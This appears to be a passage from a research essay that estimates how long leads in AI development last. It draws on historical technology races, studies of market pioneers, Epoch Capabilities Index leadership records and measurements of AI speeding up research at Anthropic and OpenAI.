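Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. All six lags are longer than a transition of days or weeks and shorter than one of decades. If the lead at AGI were as long as one of these lags and the transition to superintelligence took a year, the leader would finish the transition before its rival reached AGI in three of the six cases. It would do so in five cases if the transition took three months, and in none if it took six years.

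Several of the lags depend on what counts as the achievement. The table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to the layered design of 1953, but a lag of 36 months only fits the two-stage test of 1955. The one-month lag in human spaceflight is between Gagarin's orbit and Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which did not reach orbit. The dates for intercontinental missiles seem to be when they entered service. The Soviet Union was second to deploy one, even though it had a working missile first. Its R-7 had flown its full range in August 1957, 15 months before its American counterpart.

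Lags were once much longer, and China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. Bostrom argues that knowledge now spreads faster, and that espionage and published research often helped the follower in the races he lists. Showing that something is possible can also help rivals, because they then know the effort is worth making. He doubts that lags will shrink to nothing, since some projects will always have better staff or ideas.

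Mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison with AI, because they don't need new factories or launch sites. Bostrom's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at a British intelligence agency had known them since the early 1970s. The agency kept this secret until 1997, so for about two decades the public credited the wrong people with being first, as could happen again if an organisation built AGI in secret.

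### Companies that opened a market

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from sewing machines to personal computers. Earlier research had found that market pioneers kept about 30% of their market, but it had mostly asked surviving firms whether they were pioneers. This left out pioneers that had failed, and successful latecomers may have misremembered being first. In one widely used database, 52% of firms described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books, where possible ones published as each market emerged.

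For 36 of the categories, they compared the first firm to sell the product with the early leader, meaning the firm that had the largest market share when the market started to grow quickly:

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, though the average gap was five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis think the leaders succeeded because they saw the opportunity and committed large resources to it. In mainframe computers, for example, Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951. IBM entered two years later and dominated the market by 1955.

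The choice of categories doesn't explain the high failure rate. Twelve of the 36 came from a list of brands that had led their markets in 1923 and mostly still did in 1983, and another seven had famous pioneers, so the selection favoured pioneers if anything. The definition of failure is more questionable. Golder and Tellis count a pioneer as failed once it no longer sells the product under its original brand name. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported one critic's objection that 47% was too high because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. Whether a company counts as a pioneer also depends on how the market is defined. Xerox was a pioneer in plain-paper copiers but a follower in copying machines as a whole, which 3M and others had already sold for years.

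The length of the transition from AGI to superintelligence also matters. In the postwar markets, the pioneer led for a median of five years. A typical pioneer would still be ahead after a one-year transition, but would probably have lost its lead after ten years.

Leading a market is different from being first to a harder achievement, but Golder and Tellis also record who first built a working model of each product. This allows a rough test of whether the first to build a product was also the first to sell it. In ten of the 36 categories, their dates put the first working model at least a year before the first sale. The same firm was first to both in only three of these (video recorders, wine coolers and canned milk). A different firm made the first sale in six, and the telephone is unclear because Golder and Tellis name three people as builders, one of whom was Bell. The gap between building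 and selling was two to seven years when the same firm did both, and up to 25 years when it didn't. This fits the idea that a long transition gives others more time to overtake, though ten cases are very few and selling a product takes different skills from inventing it.

One of the six also depends on what counts as the same organisation. Golder and Tellis name Raytheon as the builder of the first microwave oven and Amana as the first seller, in 1966. Raytheon had bought Amana the year before, so by the convention of counting a company as part of whichever organisation controls it, Raytheon was first both to build one and to sell one.

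AI may be unlike most of these products. *First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that pioneers generally survived for less time in markets with strong network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. The pattern was different for more radical and more technologically intensive products, and AGI would presumably be both. How pioneers in consumer goods fared on average is therefore a weak guide to what would happen to the first AGI developer.

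### How far the comparison goes

The nuclear and space races provide two contests for first place, and the early leader won one of them. Two cases are almost no evidence of how likely an early leader is to stay ahead. Suppose a forecaster initially considers every chance of staying ahead, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. After one success and one failure, the forecaster's 95% range would still run from about 9% to 91%.

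The cases aren't a random sample either. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that people remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or doesn't. Most technologies spread gradually, and nobody remembers who was six months ahead. AGI may have no clear finishing line, so it could be more like these technologies than like nuclear weapons. The essay makes an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself, which could give a rival centuries of progress overnight, but its author doubts this will happen while computing power limits progress.

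States also differ from companies. The United States and the Soviet Union could classify their research, and neither could hire away the other's engineers by offering better pay. AI companies recruit from one another, buy chips from the same suppliers and can study each other's products, which should shorten leads. A company can also run out of money or be acquired between building AGI and building superintelligence.

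Even in the state races, the country stayed the same while the organisation changed. The US Army ran the project that built the atomic bomb, but a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in 1947 and was in charge when the US built the hydrogen bomb. NASA did not open until a year after Sputnik. These races are therefore better evidence about whether one country would be first to both AGI and superintelligence than about whether one organisation would be.

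The most important difference from AGI is that none of the earlier achievements could do the research for the next one. An atomic bomb is a component of a hydrogen bomb but can't help to design one, and a satellite can't improve a Moon rocket. After the first stage, the leader still depended on human researchers, and a determined follower could match them. The first AGI could itself work on superintelligence, and a follower without AGI would have nothing equivalent.

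One reply is that tools have long sped up research, including research on better tools. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb as early as 1945, and later calculations helped to show that the original design wouldn't work. Weapons laboratories then wanted faster computers, which encouraged engineers to build them. Chip designers also use existing computers to design the next generation of chips. On this view, AGI would strengthen a feedback loop that has existed for decades, so history would still be a reasonable guide.

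The reply is right that the loop is old, but the loop's strength affects whether a follower can overtake. Suppose the second stage would take human researchers five years, and the follower reaches the first stage ten months after the leader, as the Americans did in putting a person into orbit. If reaching the first stage makes each organisation's research 20% faster, the leader needs 50 months for the second, and a follower that works more than 1.25 times as fast as the leader can still overtake. If it makes research ten times as fast, the leader needs six months and finishes before the follower has started. In the hydrogen bomb project, computers were closer to the first case, because people still had to come up with the two-stage design.

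Whether rivals can use the same tool also matters. Intel led the world in chip manufacturing for many years and could design each generation of chips on computers that used the previous one. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, overtook it in the late 2010s. The feedback loop hadn't protected Intel, partly because anyone could buy the same computers. An AGI developer could deny rivals this access by keeping its system in-house.

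## How long leads have lasted among AI developers

AI developers have been overtaking one another for years, so their history is a better guide to how long a lead lasts than the races to build atomic bombs or Moon rockets. The most convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model.

Different models have taken different tests, so a simple average would favour models that happened to take easy ones. The index instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time, using a formula of this kind:

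expected score = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

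### Who has led since 2023

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but in many cases OpenAI was only replacing its own model. Going by the developers, dates and scores that Epoch AI lists, the lead passed from one organisation to another nine times in that period, and it has done so twice since:

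| Leader | Took the lead with | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
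| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | – |

The last change was large. Fable 5.2 scored 174, against 169 for Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI may have taken the lead back on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Early reviews of it were mixed. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

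OpenAI led for 81% of the time between March 2023 and November 2026, Anthropic for 16% and Google DeepMind for 3%. OpenAI lost the lead five times before November 2026 and regained it within three months each time. So a developer that loses the lead may soon regain it, and could still win the race.

The same dates allow a rough version of the question about AGI and superintelligence. Pick a day at random from this period, and ask whether the organisation that led on that day also led some months later:

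| Months later | Same leader, whoever led | If OpenAI led | If Anthropic or Google DeepMind led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 77% | 8% |
| 6 | 67% | 76% | 9% |
| 12 | 62% | 73% | 0% |

The overall figure hardly depends on the interval. It is also no higher than it would be if each day's leader were drawn at random according to the shares above, which would give a match 69% of the time. A forecaster who already knew that OpenAI usually led therefore seems to have gained very little from knowing who was ahead on a given day. But the data include only eleven changes of lead and one company dominates, so the percentages could look quite different after another three years.

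Some of the changes are also within the margin of error. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. In a slightly later edition of the index it was 0.3 points behind, and by September it was 0.8 points ahead. The November edition uses a new statistical method that gives probabilities instead of just a ranking. For example, Bogaart and her co-authors put the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%.

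Which model leads may also depend on what is tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. The software engineering scores may matter more for recursive self-improvement. The order also differs between indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the model that Fable 5.2 had to pass in November was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

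### From time at the top to a lead in months

The time a model spends as the best in the world can overstate or understate its developer's lead. If two equally good developers each release a model every four months, with their releases staggered by two months, each new model will be the best for two months even though neither developer is ahead. When a developer replaces its own top model with a better one, it shortens the old model's time at the top without losing any of its lead.

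A better measure is how long a second organisation took to match each record. For GPT-4, this was 352 days. For the 17 leaders listed since then, the median was 86 days. The longest was 216 days, for o3, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84 days.

Developers outside the leading group are further back. According to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of three months in an October 2025 estimate and by four months from January 2026. Four months may be too low, because the average gap in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace of 14 points a year. The UK AI Security Institute puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

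Every model that has topped the index since 2023 came from the United States, though the lead has changed hands between American companies eleven times. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The record is therefore a much better basis for forecasting which country will lead than which company will.

### What release dates leave out

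All these figures use the dates on which developers released their models, not the dates on which they had them working. A simple sum corrects for the difference:

actual lead = lead by release date + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose developer A releases a model in February and developer B releases one that matches it in April. If A had finished its model five months before release and B one month before, A's actual lead was six months. If A had finished one month before release and B five months before, B was two months ahead.

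Delays of this length are realistic. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. OpenAI's year with the top public model may therefore understate its lead. However, Anthropic also had a model in 2022 that it never released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. The index lists an early version without a score, so Mythos Preview doesn't appear in the record, which shows OpenAI leading from December 2025 until Fable 5 arrived in June. If Mythos Preview was already better than OpenAI's best model, including any it hadn't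 released, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI about two months earlier than the table shows.

By autumn 2026, it was normal for developers to withhold models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three models that finished training between July and October and were still unreleased in early November. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's figures for its base models include an internal model that is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only if one counts such internal models, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders trying to judge who is ahead today are therefore looking at models that are several months out of date, and the delay differs between companies.

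### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of a follower catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained them with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and that they performed better with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the models' full reasoning from users.

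DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It published the weights and a paper on the method, which was simpler than many people had expected. The model wrote several answers to each problem, a program checked them, and training made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. In a version trained only this way, the success rate on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000. The final training run of V3, the base model for R1, had cost about $5.6 million.

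How quickly DeepSeek caught up depends on what it had to match:

| Date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 135.8 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 133.1 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 139.7 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1, updated | DeepSeek | 142.0 |
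| 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | 145.0 |

DeepSeek's R1, released 130 days after o1-preview, beat it before any American competitor did. R1 came out 34 days after the full o1 and scored 3 points lower on the index, though many people at the time thought the two were level. DeepSeek didn't release a model that scored above o1 until the end of September 2025, more than nine months after o1, and by then GPT-5 had reached 150.

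OpenAI's actual lead was larger still. It announced o3 and published results for it on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, though the version it released in April 2025 was somewhat different. No Chinese model matched o3's score until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

DeepSeek copied the new paradigm behind OpenAI's o1 within months, at low cost, and without being told how it worked. It already had a good base model, and o1 had shown that the approach was worth trying. This suggests that an AGI developer may struggle to keep a single clever idea to itself. But DeepSeek never overtook OpenAI, because OpenAI kept improving its models while DeepSeek reproduced its earlier results.

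### Four ways to catch up

Developers have probably learned more from each other's published methods than from any other source. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. By the spring of 2023, Google's best model on the index, PaLM 2, was more than 11 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4. Although Google had invented the transformer, it trailed OpenAI for at least two years and didn't take the lead until March 2025.

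Developers have since become more careful. In late 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details risked giving others a roadmap to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI has partly gone the other way by publishing measurements of its base models, despite acknowledging that they help competitors. Rivals can use these measurements to judge how far ahead OpenAI is, but can't learn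 from them how it got there.

A follower that can query the leader's model can distil it, training its own model on the outputs, even if the leader publishes nothing. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, was a small copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the computing power to train. DeepSeek likewise trained much smaller models on about 800,000 outputs from R1.

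Copying a competitor's model is harder to prove. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained text written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The practice was still going on that October, when thezvi's *AI #190* covered "massive fraudulent distillation". How much of the open-weight developers' progress came from distillation is hard to determine.

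Hiring is a slower way to catch up. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory and recruited researchers from OpenAI and other competitors with very large pay offers. Llama 4 Maverick had been about seven months behind the best model of its time. Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, came out in April 2026 and was less than five months behind. But Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, was about six months behind. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the temporary gain can't be credited to the new staff alone.

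Theft has led to at least one conviction. In January 2026 a US jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. According to thezvi, OpenAI caught an employee planting a listening device later that year. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the weights of an old version of one of the French company's models. None of these cases is known to have put a follower ahead. But a successful theft might stay secret, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often theft happens or how much it helps.

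### How much computing power a follower needs

A follower that draws level by copying still needs extra speed to finish first, and so probably more computing power. Epoch's estimates for individual models show how unequal developers are:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10^24 calculations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 141.8 |
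| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 | 143.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.2 |

The figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are labelled speculative, and all of them leave out the experiments that came before the final model. Even so, computing power alone doesn't decide the order. xAI used more than seven times as much as OpenAI did for GPT-5 and got a slightly weaker model. Eight and a half months after GPT-5, DeepSeek came within a point of it with about a seventh of the computing power.

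For a race to superintelligence, total computing power matters more than what went into any one model. If speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.6, as in the growth models, a follower that starts three months behind an otherwise identical leader needs the following:

| Leader's transition | Speed the follower must exceed | Computing power the follower must exceed | Share of the two developers' total |
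|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 3.2 times the leader's | 76% |
| 12 months | 1.33 times | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 24 months | 1.14 times | 1.25 times | 56% |
| 60 months | 1.05 times | 1.09 times | 52% |

An advantage of 25% is within reach of several American companies, but a threefold advantage would be difficult for most of them. Companies' shares of computing capacity can also change quickly. Bogaart and her co-authors report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, about 60% of the world's capacity is always less than a year old. A company that started with nothing and bought a third of one year's new chips would own about a fifth of the world's capacity at the end of that year.

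Chinese developers are in a weaker position because about 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, adds that trade data suggest $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia, but that wouldn't close the gap. If a Chinese developer and an American competitor each had the same share of their country's chips, the American would have about seven times the computing power and, on the same assumption, would move more than three times as fast. Without outside help, Chinese developers should have been falling further behind. Their lag has stayed between 4 and 14 months, so copying probably makes up much of the difference.

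### Would the pattern survive AGI?

This record can be read as evidence that the first AGI developer will probably be overtaken. Leads of about three months are normal, knowing who leads on a given day has by itself done little to predict who will lead later, and a small company with few chips copied the most important recent advance within months. If the transition to superintelligence takes several years and developers go on as they have, the first AGI developer will at best have the kind of advantage OpenAI has had, where it is often ahead but regularly loses the lead.

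Alternatively, these leads may not be a guide to later ones, because people did most of the research at the time. A leader in 2024 had a better product than its competitors, but not a much better research workforce. By late 2026 this had begun to change, at least at Anthropic, where METR attributes most of a recent acceleration to AI.

So far, the change hasn't made leads any longer. The ten record-holders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 had a median lead of 94 days, and the seven from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 had a median of 86 days. This is only weak evidence for the first reading. If AI speeds up every leading developer equally, leads measured in time should stay the same anyway. And if a developer were extending its lead with internal models, a record of public releases might not show it until much later.

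The ways followers catch up are better evidence, because most of them need the leader's cooperation or a lot of time. Distillation stops if the leader doesn't let outsiders use its best model. Developers stop publishing methods once they decide the methods are too useful to rivals, as Anthropic already has with some of its results. Meta's hiring took most of a year to produce a model, and hiring would help less if the most productive researchers were AI systems, which can't change employers. The remaining ways are theft and independent rediscovery, which DeepSeek managed with o1. If the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes years, either could still let a follower catch up, and the record since 2023 is a fair guide. If it takes a few months and the leader keeps its AGI in-house, a follower would have to do in weeks what took DeepSeek four months, and would then need enough chips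 to run what it had copied.

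## Experiments and measurements of AI doing AI research

A developer that builds AGI first could set it to work on superintelligence before anyone else has AGI, which is its best reason to expect to stay ahead. Weaker systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, and people have begun to measure how much they do and how much faster progress has become. Anthropic and OpenAI produced most of the figures, and outsiders have checked only some of them. Even a large speed-up would do little to keep the leader ahead if its rivals could buy the same AI assistance.

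### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index to track how much of its AI research is done by its model, Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

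Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to fixing broken training runs. It then had Claude rate each one from Slack messages and other work records. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, gives the share of the work that Claude led in each month of 2026 from March. The February figure comes from Mint:

| Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
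|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

By August Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but it was fully autonomous in none of it.

Claude is rating itself, so its ratings could be biased. Anthropic compared them with staff ratings, and the two matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude seems to be at least as consistent as a human rater. But this comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the staff both make, such as giving AI too much credit for a task because it wrote most of the code.

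The share of the work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. If everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because someone still has to supervise the tasks that Claude leads. It also matters which tasks are left. Epoch AI mapped 62 tasks at leading developers and judged that AI typically leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, what to release and how to divide up the computing power.

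### Tests of particular research skills

Tests with a definite score avoid the problem of rating. In one Anthropic test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains an AI model. It made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A summary by Gaugr gives the same figures. This is a huge improvement at one skill, but that skill is unusually easy to practise, since anyone can check an answer by running the program and timing it. The possible speed-up may also be limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code already uses half of what a chip can do, rewriting it can at most double its speed. They also report that recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

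AI systems have also become good at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a system must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

Choosing what research to do next is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If this improvement reflects real judgement, it matters more than the 52-fold speed-up, because people still make nearly all decisions about which research to pursue.

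AI has done less well on whole research projects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models may do better. Proposing projects may be easier for AI than completing them, since *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-generated ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones.

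### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The share of such tasks that agents completed without help was therefore less than half their overall success rate. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

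By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from these agents for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so the agents may not account for all of the increase. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

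### How much faster progress has become

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the pace of progress directly. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

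METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

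That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic was behind in 2025 and part of its apparent acceleration was catching up. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

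METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident, The Indian Express reports, that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. On that estimate, forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculate, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. So far AI has sped up progress mainly by helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

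Anthropic's redactions mean that outsiders must take much of this on trust, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The data also fit a one-off jump about as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If it was a one-off jump, Anthropic will continue at twice its old pace, and the first AGI developer would have much less reason to expect its lead to keep growing.

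Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and did not find a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. These statements differ less than they seem to, because an estimate of 1.97 with wide error bars is consistent with both "not yet two" and "about two".

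### What staff say about their own productivity

Researchers report much larger gains for themselves than METR found for the company. Cunningham and colleagues and The Indian Express give these averages, except that the third figure is half of the fourth:

| Who | Using | Self-reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers in a METR survey | AI tools of early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times |
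| Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times |
| Anthropic staff | Anthropic's best internal model | about 12 times |

The upward trend is probably real, but the levels are hard to believe. The last two rows come from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how poorly people judge such things. Even if the answers are accurate, the overall pace of research may only have doubled, because a researcher who does individual tasks twelve times as fast still has to wait for experiments, and labour is only one input to research.

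The volume of code has the same problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, who works at METR, has used this rise to estimate the effect on research, though colleagues there disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. If engineers once spent half their time coding, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, then making coding instantaneous would let them complete twice as many projects and write twice as much code, but no more. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck. Or it may just mean that writing code now takes so little effort that engineers do it for ideas they would once have dropped.

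### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, who also co-wrote METR's assessment of Anthropic, and his colleagues calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining when each index point raises research effort by 15%. Their calculation starts with a roughly 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which raises the index by 6.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by 2.7, or about 15% per point with continuous compounding. This assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, as it roughly has in the past, when both tripled each year.

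They estimate the actual figure at 9% by taking the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview and spreading it, as compound growth, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They regard the fourfold figure as an overestimate, and a smaller gain would put the loop even further below the threshold.

In the later polls, self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. That works out to 15% per point only if the internal model was about five points better, which is about two months' progress at Anthropic's recent pace. If the models were three or four months apart, the doubling works out to roughly 7% to 10% per point, much the same as before. So even taken at face value, the twelvefold figure doesn't show that the loop has reached the threshold.

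That could change quickly, since the effect of each point is rising and METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Developers already have most of the missing numbers, such as how much they spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months, but it has not disclosed the share itself.

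### Does the leader keep the gain?

A rival can rent a released model and use it for its own research. The leader's private advantage therefore depends largely on how much better its internal model is than the one it sells, and developers now often withhold their best models for months. The closest thing to a measurement of this advantage again comes from Anthropic's staff polls. Based on these polls, if the best model a competitor could rent were only as good as Mythos 5, its researchers would get about half the boost that Anthropic's researchers get from the internal model.

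Half the boost doesn't mean half the pace. A twelvefold gain in self-reported productivity is about 3.6 doublings, and it went along with progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, one doubling is worth about 16%. A rival limited to the older model would then progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to, against 2 times for the leader. This is a crude conversion, but it gives a sense of what is at stake. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when it doubles its pace, and both developers hold their new pace from then on:

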